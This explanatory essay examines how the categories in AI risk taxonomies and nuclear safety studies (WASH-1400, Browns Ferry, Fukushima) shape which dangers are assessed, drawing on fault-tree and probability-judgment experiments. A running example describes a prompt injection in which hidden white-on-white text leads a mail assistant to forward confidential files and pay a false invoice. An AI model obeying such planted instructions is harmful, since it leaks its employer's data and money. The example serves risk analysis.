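# How the categories in AI risk taxonomies decide which dangers get assessed

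## What a risk taxonomy does, and three ways it can go wrong

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting possible harms before assessing them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 entries from 74 documents, each with its own classification of AI risks. Developers can use such lists to decide what to test in a new model, and auditors can use them to plan their audits.

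In risk management, a taxonomy's categories come before the findings. ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, divides risk assessment into three steps in its general standard on risk management. An organisation first identifies its risks by finding and describing them. It then analyses them to learn, among other things, how likely and how severe they are. Last, it evaluates them by comparing the results with criteria it set beforehand and deciding whether to act. Taxonomies are used in the first step, and what people overlook there tends to stay overlooked. In the previous edition of the standard, ISO (2009) warned that a risk nobody identifies at this stage will not enter any further analysis.

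### The vocabulary of risk, and a mail assistant

An AI agent working as a firm's mail assistant might read the mail, search the web, send messages and pay small invoices. An outsider could send it a message that looks like an ordinary query but contains hidden instructions, for instance in white text on a white background. If the assistant obeys them, it might forward confidential files to an address outside the firm and pay a false invoice.

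ISO has standard terms for describing risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts ISO's vocabulary unchanged, defines a *risk* as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers prefer a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm to people, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives that definition priority for advanced AI. A *risk source* is any element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. A *hazard* is a source of potential harm. Ziosi and colleagues treat hazards as one class of risk source, meaning a property, condition or state, such as high voltage, that causes harm once something activates it. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a *consequence* is an outcome of an event that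 affects someone's objectives.

The mail assistant cannot reliably distinguish a message it should read from an order it should follow. This weakness is a hazard, but it does no damage until somebody exploits it. If the firm has also never settled who must approve a payment, that unclear authority is a risk source but not a hazard. The event is the outsider's takeover of the assistant, and the consequences are the lost files and money. A *scenario* is one specified path from source to harm, such as from the hidden text to the false payment.

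ISO adds that a single event can have several causes and several consequences. Whoever classifies the event has to choose which of them to name, and that choice causes much of the trouble with taxonomies.

### From a category to a test

Once a risk has a name, it can have an owner, whom ISO defines as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage it. It can also be entered in a risk register, an organisation's record of its risks. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021), the Malaysian edition of an international guide to assessment techniques, lists owners, actions, budgets and timelines as possible contents of a register. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must likewise assign ownership of risk, and must document in a report on the model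 how they identify, analyse and mitigate risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that they repeat the process until the level of risk is acceptable across all identified risks. This test does not cover risks that the company has not identified.

Tests and thresholds also attach to names. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, follow one named risk, the leakage of personal data, all the way to a grade. They work for the audit firm Eticas and so have an interest in the method, but they show each step:

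1. They split the risk into mechanisms. In one of these, disclosure, the model reveals personal data that somebody entered during use.
2. They choose a measure, the share of trials in which the model reveals the data, here an email address.
3. They take results for an early version of GPT-4 from a public benchmark. With no example to imitate, the model revealed the address in 0% of trials. After one example of a model giving such data away the rate was 51%, and after three examples it was 84%.
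4. They convert the rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale that ends at 5. The worst result sets the grade, which is E, the lowest.

The figures come from an old model under benchmark conditions and are weak evidence about current models. The procedure is more instructive, because it shows how the category determines the severity assigned to a given rate. The top severity level starts at 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, in which the model repeats personal data from its training, on the ground that the user of a memorising model has no idea that anything is leaking. A rate of 40% therefore gets the highest severity rating for memorisation and a lower one for disclosure.

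Eticas also lists a third mechanism, contamination between customers, but had no test for it and left its slot in the audit scheme empty. Naming a risk therefore doesn't guarantee a test, though it does make a missing test visible. The wording of a category also affects what gets tested. In the version of the taxonomy that Eticas used, the category covered "PII", personally identifiable information. If the mail assistant's confidential files were price lists, a tester who read the category strictly would have skipped them. The current version has a broader category, the leakage of sensitive information.

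Dividing a risk more finely can also change its rank. According to the Standards Malaysia guide, more detailed identification produces more scenarios, each with a lower likelihood. A firm that enters "fraud through the mail assistant" as one risk may rank it near the top of the register. If the firm enters separate risks for each supplier, they may all look negligible.

A risk that a taxonomy doesn't name usually gets no owner, test, threshold or line in a report. A risk removed from one list can still receive attention elsewhere, though. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework for severe risks and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Naming a risk also doesn't establish whether it matters in a given case. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) notes that taxonomies give little guidance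 on which entries apply to a particular use. For example, a false summary may be harmless when the source is a film review but harmful when it is a legal contract.

### What the categories sort by

A *sorting principle* is the feature by which a taxonomy divides risks. The Standards Malaysia guide mentions two common ones, the source of a risk and its consequence. Lists of AI risks use both. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), IBM's Risk Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. One of the two classifications by Slattery and colleagues sorts them largely by the area in which harm occurs. Their other classification uses three more principles, the actor, the intent and the timing.

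| Sorting principle | Example of categories | Where the mail assistant's case would go |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Discrimination, privacy loss, misinformation | Privacy loss, with the stolen money left over |
| Source | Training data, inference, output, non-technical, agentic | Inference, for the malicious input, or agentic, for the payment |
| Actor | Human, AI | Human, who wrote the message, or AI, which sent the files |
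| Intent | Intentional, unintentional | Intentional for the outsider, unintentional for the firm |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment | After, although the weakness is older |

Even a list with a single sorting principle leaves room for argument, as the right-hand column shows. A list that mixes principles has a more serious problem, because it can cover some risks twice and omit others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) contains a table of ethical risks that lists "misinformation harms", a kind of harm, beside "malicious use", an intent. If misinformation and privacy loss can each happen deliberately or by accident, a list with only the entries "misinformation" and "malicious use" covers deliberate misinformation twice, accidental misinformation and deliberate privacy loss once each, and accidental privacy loss not at all.

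Adding an entry for privacy fills the gap, but deliberate privacy loss then fits under two entries. Any new entry that cuts across the old ones causes the same problem, so making a mixed list more complete tends to create overlap. Taxonomists normally aim to avoid both gaps and overlap. Slattery and colleagues found that many existing AI risk taxonomies favour completeness and let risks span several categories, while others stay compact and leave some risks out.

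### Merging, missing and double counting

The outsider both attacked the mail assistant and used it, but a single label such as "AI security incident" merges the two. The assistant was first a target, meaning a system that somebody attacks, corrupts or steals, and then an instrument, meaning a system that somebody uses to harm others. Testing it as a target means measuring how often hidden instructions take control, while testing it as an instrument means finding out what a captured assistant could do with its access to files and money. A team that runs only the first test may report a low rate of capture and miss that one capture is enough to empty an account. A team that thinks only of misuse may test whether the assistant refuses a dishonest user, even though every user at this firm is honest.

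Suppose next that the false invoice bears the name of a real supplier, which uses its own AI agent to answer mail. The assistant asks the supplier whether the invoice is genuine. The supplier's agent finds that the firm is a customer and replies that everything is in order, so the assistant pays. Each system's behavior would look sensible if that system were tested alone, because the assistant checked before paying and the supplier's agent answered a customer promptly. The harm is an *interaction risk*, which arises from the combination of systems and doesn't show when each is examined separately, so a list of single-system risks leaves it out.

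Such lists are common. Slattery and colleagues found risks from multiple agents in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed, though this figure measures how often frameworks include the category, not how often the danger occurs. Whether these risks are left out also depends on where an assessor draws the boundary of the system. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list the dependencies of an AI system built from many suppliers' parts, which leaves blind spots where the parts meet. ISO advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the source, which is broader than much of this practice.

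The last error is *double counting*, which means counting one scenario under two or more categories and then adding the categories up. After one bad message, the firm's security team records an intrusion, the finance department a fraud and the data protection officer a privacy breach. All three are right, and each may need the entry to do their own job. The harm comes when a manager adds up the registers and counts the one message as three incidents. The guide from Standards Malaysia warns that simply summing risks gives no reliable basis for decisions.

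Careful wording will not prevent this. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents a taxonomy of 15 risk categories for AI agents in the workplace and checks it for overlap by comparing the text of the definitions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning. These low scores show that the definitions are distinct, but not that the categories pick out different events. The terms "fraud" and "privacy breach" have little wording in common, yet the mail assistant did both within minutes.

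### The case for having categories

A written list is still worth having despite these problems. A team without one works from whatever categories its members have in mind, and outsiders can't inspect those.

A shared list also lets people discover that they mean different things by the same word. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which some authors use when discussing models that leak their training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance. Written lists can also be compared side by side, which helps expose blind spots. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* compares its 15 categories with ten established classifications and finds gaps in the older lists. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends taxonomies for this purpose, with the caution that a list may look more complete than it is.

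Comparison over time needs fixed categories as well. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, describes a trial in which a language model labelled 100 mentions of AI risk in its own words. It classified 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. Anyone following a trend would first have to merge them. The study's fixed list of ten categories lets researchers compare counts from one year to the next, and the trial turned up no major theme that the list had left out. This supports the list less than it might seem to, because the passages came from a set that people had already marked as mentions of risk, and four of the ten categories never came up. The trial could show that the list fits what companies write, but not whether it omits dangers that companies don't mention.

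That limit applies to checklists and taxonomies in general, which, according to the Malaysian edition, "address what is already known or imagined". The same guide says they make wide expertise available to non-experts, but warns that fixed categories steer thinking in particular directions. We need evidence to judge how strong this effect is and what drawbacks it has.

Some of that evidence predates the current interest in AI. Reactor accidents can be compared with the causes that engineers had listed beforehand. Fault tree experiments test whether leaving a branch out of a diagram of causes changes people's estimates of how likely the remaining branches are. Applying three engineering methods (HAZOP, FMEA and STPA) to the same AI assistant tests whether the choice of method changes which dangers analysts find.

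The first of the six cases from AI, the MIT AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues, tests how well risks can be sorted by who causes them, why and when. The second tests what is lost when a taxonomy merges attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. The third concerns what a company must assess under the EU Code of Practice, which includes types of risk, sources of risk and four named risks. The fourth uses company safety frameworks to show what happens to a danger after its category is added or removed. The fifth uses risks between AI systems, and risks that build up slowly, to test lists designed around one system and one sudden failure. The sixth uses probabilistic risk assessment, which attaches numbers to scenarios and combines them, to test how far overlapping categories can distort a total.

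## Nuclear reactors: accidents that the list of causes left out

In the early 1970s, no commercial water-cooled reactor in the United States had ever melted down, so nobody could estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones. The Atomic Energy Commission still wanted an estimate, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's plan to calculate the probabilities of a very large number of chains of component failures and add them up.

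The work took 60 people three years. By then the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as sponsor, and it published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year across the 100 reactors they expected to be running by 1980. They estimated that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many.

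### From a broken pipe to a probability

In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2017) calls such studies "veritable forests of event trees and fault trees". Both kinds of diagram are simple when small.

An *initiating event* is the failure or disturbance that starts an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. An *event tree* starts with that event and moves forward in time, splitting at each safety system that should respond into one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is one scenario. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted result, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces backward to the smaller failures that could produce it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen to produce the result, and an "or" gate joins failures that can each produce it alone.

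Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling has two pumps that share one power supply, and either pump is enough. The probability of failure when needed is 0.002 for the power supply and 0.01 for each pump. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. The fault tree adds the probabilities of the two ways to lose cooling, which gives about 0.0021. The event tree multiplies this by the frequency of the pipe break, which gives about two core melts per million years.

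The total for the plant is the sum of such products over all the initiating events on the list. Leaving an event off the list therefore has the same effect as giving it a frequency of zero, and more careful work on the other branches can't correct this. Overlooking a cause of pipe breaks can be harmless if the figure for pipe breaks comes from records of broken pipes, since those records already include breaks whose cause nobody thought of. The omission is a problem when the cause also damages the equipment meant to stop the accident.

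The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to WASH-1400, works through a pipe break in more detail. One version of the tree has a fork for each of the five safety functions that follow the break, which gives 32 sequences. The engineers then removed the forks that made no physical difference. For example, if the first injection of emergency water fails, the core will melt whether or not the plant can recirculate water later, so that path needs no fork for recirculation. Twelve sequences remained, and the engineers added a thirteenth for a loss of electric power, which would stop nearly all the emergency systems at once.

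Pruning made the work feasible. For a large pipe break in one of the two reactor types, it cut roughly 4,000 conceivable sequences to about 150. It also narrowed the search for shared causes of failure, because the team looked for these only in the remaining sequences. The team still found some, such as a tank that supplied water to three emergency systems in one reactor. Combining the systems' fault trees revealed the tank as a single weak point because analysts had included it in each tree.

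### Why the engineers trusted their list

The team used physics to work out which kinds of accident could cause a large release of radioactivity, as the NRC appendix explains. Nearly all of a plant's radioactivity is in the reactor core, and a large release can happen only if the fuel melts. Fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. That can happen because the reactor loses its coolant, or because of a *transient*, a disturbance that raises the reactor's power or reduces the capacity to remove heat. The team listed the accidents known from years of licensing work under these two headings, then searched for new ones.

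This taxonomy is unusually strong because its top level follows from how reactors work and leaves little room for a third kind of meltdown. The level below is weaker. "Reduced capacity to remove heat" covers every cause in principle, but a calculation requires specific causes and their frequencies. The appendix covered only failures that begin in the plant's own equipment. The main report covered earthquakes, tornadoes and plane crashes in a separate chapter, and the team considered accidents from them very unlikely because of how plants are designed.

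The NRC summary concedes there is "no way of proving" that the team had considered every sequence, but it calls a significant omission unlikely. Critics attacked this claim and much else, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) agreed that no event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. Instead of demanding completeness, they asked a question that could be answered, which was whether the missing sequences would change the total risk by a factor of two or more.

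In the three years since publication nobody had found a sequence that important, but the committee still disagreed about what to conclude. Some members thought that unknown sequences would add little, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be highly confident about the sum of known and unknown sequences in such a complex system. The committee as a whole was unconvinced by the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk, and it could cite a recent case involving fire.

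### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks. According to the NRC, the candle set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around cables. The fire spread along the cables and damaged the reactor building and the room where the plant's cables came together, below the control room.

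The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that the fire started at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, the operators saw controls and instruments behave strangely, especially those for emergency cooling. They shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later they lost electrical boards that powered the cooling systems. At 1:00, while the core was still giving off heat, the main steam valves closed, cutting off steam to the condenser and to the turbines that drove the normal water pumps.

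The plant's backup systems for such an emergency were split into two divisions that were supposed to be separate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both divisions failed, which nobody had expected. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) recounts that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling of one reactor and most of that of its neighbour. The operators lowered the pressure in the first reactor so that a pump from another part of the plant could push water in.

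That improvisation depended on relief valves to keep the pressure down. Lewis and colleagues report that seven of the eleven valves failed early and the other four after five and a half hours. That left only a small pump meant for the control rods to supply water, and it could not have kept up for long. The staff repaired the valves in time. The committee also found that the plant had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so fault trees for a plant built to specification would not have described this one.

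The committee concluded that WASH-1400 did not predict the fire, because fire does not stand out in the study as an important way for an accident to start. The study did list the general type of accident, a shutdown followed by a loss of cooling. But the fire, which a candle started, caused several of the failures in that sequence at once, within an afternoon. Multiplying the separate failure rates of the pumps, valves and controls would have given a tiny probability for that combination.

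Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final version and estimated that, once it had started, the chance of a meltdown was about one in 300. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether this was too high or too low, but they criticised one step of the calculation. The last four valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because frequent use had emptied it. The team had treated the failure as random in time, with an average of five and a half hours, and so calculated a 63% chance that they would fail sooner than that. Lewis and colleagues said that the same reasoning would give a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

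The NRC's review group on the fire included Saul Levine, the staff director of WASH-1400. The group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), led to new guidelines within months and a stricter regulation in 1980. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, the central requirement of the 1980 rule is that the owner must show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive a fire in any one room or area.

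This rule groups equipment by location, whereas the fault trees group it by function. Two pumps can be on different branches of a fault tree even though their cables run through the same tray, and an engineer who checks the plant room by room is much more likely to notice the shared tray.

### When safeguards fail together

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components through one cause. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to include it in a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that one safeguard fails when the plant needs it, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures whose cause disables the other safeguard too. The probability that both fail is then approximately

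β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both safeguards fail, and the second is the probability that both fail from separate causes. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.01 and they share no causes of failure, both fail with probability 0.0001. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the probability without shared causes.

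| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

The right-hand column assumes that the shared cause disables all three safeguards. Lewis and colleagues use the independent case, where each safeguard fails one time in a hundred and all three fail together one time in a million, to explain why engineers put so much faith in several layers of defence. If a shared cause is behind one failure in ten, the chance that all three fail is a thousand times larger, and the third safeguard barely reduces it. Money spent on separating the first two safeguards, or on building them differently, would reduce it more. The same applies to a mail assistant whose payments pass two checks that both run on one language model.

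Unlike a list of causes, the model works without anyone naming the shared cause. An analyst can estimate β by counting how often similar components have failed together. But the estimate reflects only the kinds of failure on record. Records of pumps failing in pairs after bad maintenance are little help in assessing a fire that destroys pumps, valves and power cables together. The analyst also has to decide which components belong in one group, which is another act of classification. If the Browns Ferry engineers had applied a beta factor to each type of pump, they would still have missed the cables.

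Rasmussen's team argued that failure rates should account for common causes throughout the analysis, and in places they calculated upper and lower bounds for them. Lewis and colleagues object that the team did this only for event trees they had already selected on other grounds. A common cause might make a sequence likely, but the team would already have discarded it without checking.

The committee preferred to address the causes directly. It said most of them were known and named eight groups: fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and flying debris, massive electrical failures, human error, floods and tsunamis, and storms. If a plant could withstand these, it would matter much less whether the trees were complete. This is sensible engineering, but it addresses the gaps in one list by relying on another, shorter list.

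### What the number was worth, and what the ranking was worth

The review did not uphold the study's headline figure. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error, which Rasmussen's team had set at a factor of five either way, were too narrow. The committee blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes. It also found errors that made the probabilities too high, such as ignoring trained people's ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry.

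The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was less critical of the figure. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the results were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. EPRI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and there had been too few accidents to show which side was right.

The summary at the front of the study attracted the harshest criticism. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the summary presented the low probabilities so confidently that it hid their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the summary and saying that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But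 the commission kept the method. It let its staff use the results to compare accident sequences where the data allowed, and told them to look again at fires, earthquakes and common causes.

The study was best at comparing sequences. In one reactor type, Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core melts was a valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. The team also divided pipe breaks by size, because each size requires different equipment. For that reactor type, the NRC appendix has separate trees for openings wider than six inches, from two to six inches, and from half an inch to two inches. With a single entry for "pipe break", engineers might have designed for the worst break and assumed that it covered the rest.

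The small breaks, transients and human error turned out to matter a good deal. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Six months later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it was shut. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the reactor suffered severe damage.

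The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called it a small-break loss of coolant and found that the NRC had paid too little attention to breaks of this size because it had concentrated on large ones. According to *Attitudes and Practices*, a part of the commission's report, the size mattered because lesser accidents can develop slowly, in which case the outcome depends on what people do, and because combinations of minor failures are much more common than huge accidents. *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, written by one of the commissioners, points out that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand.

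One accident can't confirm a probability, so Three Mile Island doesn't restore confidence in the estimate of one in 20,000, but it does support the ranking. The failure also differed from the one at Browns Ferry, where the analysts had given a cause too little weight. At Three Mile Island, the relevant entry was on the list with a warning attached, but the regulator set its priorities using an older idea of which accidents were serious.

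### Several reactors on one site

WASH-1400 gave its main result per reactor per year, and later assessments mostly did the same. Multiplying that figure by the number of reactors gives the number of core melts to expect each year, but doesn't show whether several will happen at once.

Suppose that two reactors stand side by side and each has a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. If the melts are independent, the chance that both reactors melt in the same year is one in 400 million. If a tenth of each reactor's melts come from a shared cause that melts both, the chance is about one in 200,000, or 2,000 times higher. Each reactor's own risk is the same in both cases, so an assessor who examines the reactors separately could get every number right and have nowhere to record the difference.

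In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Floods and tsunamis had been on the Lewis committee's list of common causes for more than 30 years, but the unit of analysis was a single reactor, so an accident at several reactors did not fit. *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021), a report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, draws two lessons. Reactors and stores of used fuel on one site can affect each other, and simultaneous accidents can overstretch shared equipment and responders. At Fukushima, explosions and radiation from some reactors interrupted outdoor work that others needed.

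These are interaction risks in the strict sense, because the plan for one reactor may rely on the same generator or repair crew as the plan for the reactor next door.

The boundary affected most nuclear sites. In a 2017 presentation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 138 sites with more than one reactor out of 192 worldwide, and it blamed a "one reactor at-a-time mind-set" in safety assessment. *IAEA Project* (Coman and Poghosyan, 2018) dates the agency's first project on the subject to 2012–2015 and reports that its member states then asked for more. The agency has since issued guidance, *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*, which shows analysts who know single-reactor methods how to extend them to a whole site and to several external events.

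Methods for assessing accidents that involve several reactors are least developed for the harm those accidents cause. Nuclear engineers divide a risk assessment into three levels: damage to the core, release of radioactivity, and consequences for people and the environment. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) contains a detailed multi-reactor method for the first level, but only principles for the second and a "path forward" for the third.

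Analysts also need to decide what a site-wide figure should count, a choice the IAEA presentation listed among the tasks still to be done. Adding up the two reactors in the example gives one core melt in 10,000 years, which is correct as a count of melted cores. But if every accident struck both reactors, there would be one accident in 20,000 years, with two cores melting each time. That site would rate the same as one where reactors fail separately under a limit on core melts, but would look twice as safe under a limit on accidents, even though emergency crews would face two failing reactors every time.

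## Fault tree experiments: how a list changes people's estimates

The Lewis committee had to judge how much of a reactor's risk lay in accidents missing from the fault trees. In the same year, 1978, three psychologists published an experiment on how well people make such judgments, using the example of a car that won't start. Their paper, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), notes that fault trees can be drawn in many formats and that people don't always choose one deliberately. If the format changes the estimates, then expert estimates partly reflect how the diagram was laid out.

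### The car that won't start

In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), three groups of college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided the delays among the causes in a diagram. One group saw six named causes, each broken down into more specific faults, and a seventh entry for "all other problems". The other two groups saw only three of the six named causes and the "all other problems" entry. Every group read that the list of named causes was probably incomplete.

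| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

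The last row is calculated from the first group's answers. That group gave 20% to the starting system, 14% to ignition, 5% to mischief and 8% to other problems. Someone with the same beliefs whose diagram lacks the first three causes should put all four shares, 47%, under "all other problems". The students who saw the shorter diagram put 14% there. They gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% although they had no new information about batteries.

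Nobody compared the answers with records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, not that the full diagram produced the right ones. A second study found the same pattern. People with a pruned diagram also thought that failures to start were less likely overall, which is a worse problem for a safety assessment. Removing large sections of the diagram had little effect on how complete people judged it to be.

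The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full diagram gave 6% to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches gave 22%, but they needed to give 44% to be consistent with the first group. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics reached about half the required figure, compared with about a third for the students, but with only 29 mechanics the difference may be due to chance.

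### Splitting an entry

Dividing an entry has the opposite effect from deleting one. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a short description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, of an ectopic pregnancy and of "none of the above". The other half received a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses, which the first list had left under "none of the above".

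The two lists covered the same possibilities. On the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The long list split that category into four, which together received 69%, and the doctors' estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

A list can also change what people do. In another test, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had a fever and a headache. They all read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw only sinusitis as an example, and the other half saw sinusitis and four more diagnoses, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second. Of these results, this one is closest to the situation of someone who reads a risk taxonomy and decides which tests to run.

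### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation for such results. In ordinary probability theory a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. If either *A* or *B* must be true, but not both, the judged probability of *A* is

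*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose a manager wonders whether the mail assistant's next serious failure will be a false payment or something else. If the manager gives each a support of 3, the probability of a false payment is 3/6, or 50%. A colleague then spells out "something else" as leaked files, deleted mail or an insulting reply to a customer, and the manager gives these a support of 2, 2 and 1. If these add up in full, "something else" now has a support of 5, and the probability of a false payment drops to 3/8, or about 38%, even though the manager has no new evidence about the assistant.

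The support for "something else" rose from 3 to 5 because of the theory's other assumption, subadditivity. If a broad description *H* divides into the parts *H*₁ and *H*₂, then

*s*(*H*) ≤ *s*(*H*₁ or *H*₂) ≤ *s*(*H*₁) + *s*(*H*₂)

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses homicide to illustrate *unpacking*, which means listing the parts of a category. People give "homicide" no more support, and usually less, than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

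Unpacking works partly by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. Without a list, they rely on what comes to mind, and dramatic events come to mind too easily. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers ran over three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People judged accidents and diseases to be equally deadly. A vague entry such as "other" leaves readers relying on this skewed memory.

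Attention also affects estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one outcome. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%. The physicians are unlikely to have forgotten that patients can live for five years. They gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the others.

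Evidence can make the problem worse. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course, then asked for the probability of each major. All but seven participants gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger for a course that fits all four majors, such as statistics, than for physics, which fits none of them well. The researchers suggest that the more evidence people have for the possibility they are judging, the less they break down the alternatives. A well-documented danger on an AI risk list might similarly make the unlisted ones seem less likely than they are.

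In some later experiments, however, unpacking didn't raise estimates when the details were unlikely, so adding a few far-fetched examples to a category may not make people take it more seriously.

### Starting from equal shares

The number of entries in a list can change people's estimates even when nobody has forgotten anything. Someone considering whether Sunday will be next week's hottest day knows that a week has seven days. They may still think of only two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, which suggests a probability of 1/2. If they think of the seven days instead, that suggests 1/7.

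Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this effect *partition dependence*. They suggest that people who face a list of *n* entries start by giving each one a share of 1/*n*, then adjust the shares to fit what they believe, but not far enough. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model that mixes the two ingredients in fixed proportions. In a simple version, with λ (lambda) for the weight on equal shares,

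judged share = λ × (1/*n*) + (1 − λ) × believed share

The Stanford doctors' answers partly fit this idea. Equal shares would be 33% on the three-entry list and 17% on the six-entry list, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% and 16%. But their figures imply about 19% and 15% for an ectopic pregnancy, so they weren't simply dividing by the number of entries.

The car experiment fits the equal-shares explanation less well. With four entries, an equal share for "all other problems" is 25%. Students who started there and adjusted toward the consistent answers of 47% and 61% should have ended up in between, but they gave 14% and 23%. Forgotten causes can explain why the answers fell below 25%, which equal shares can't.

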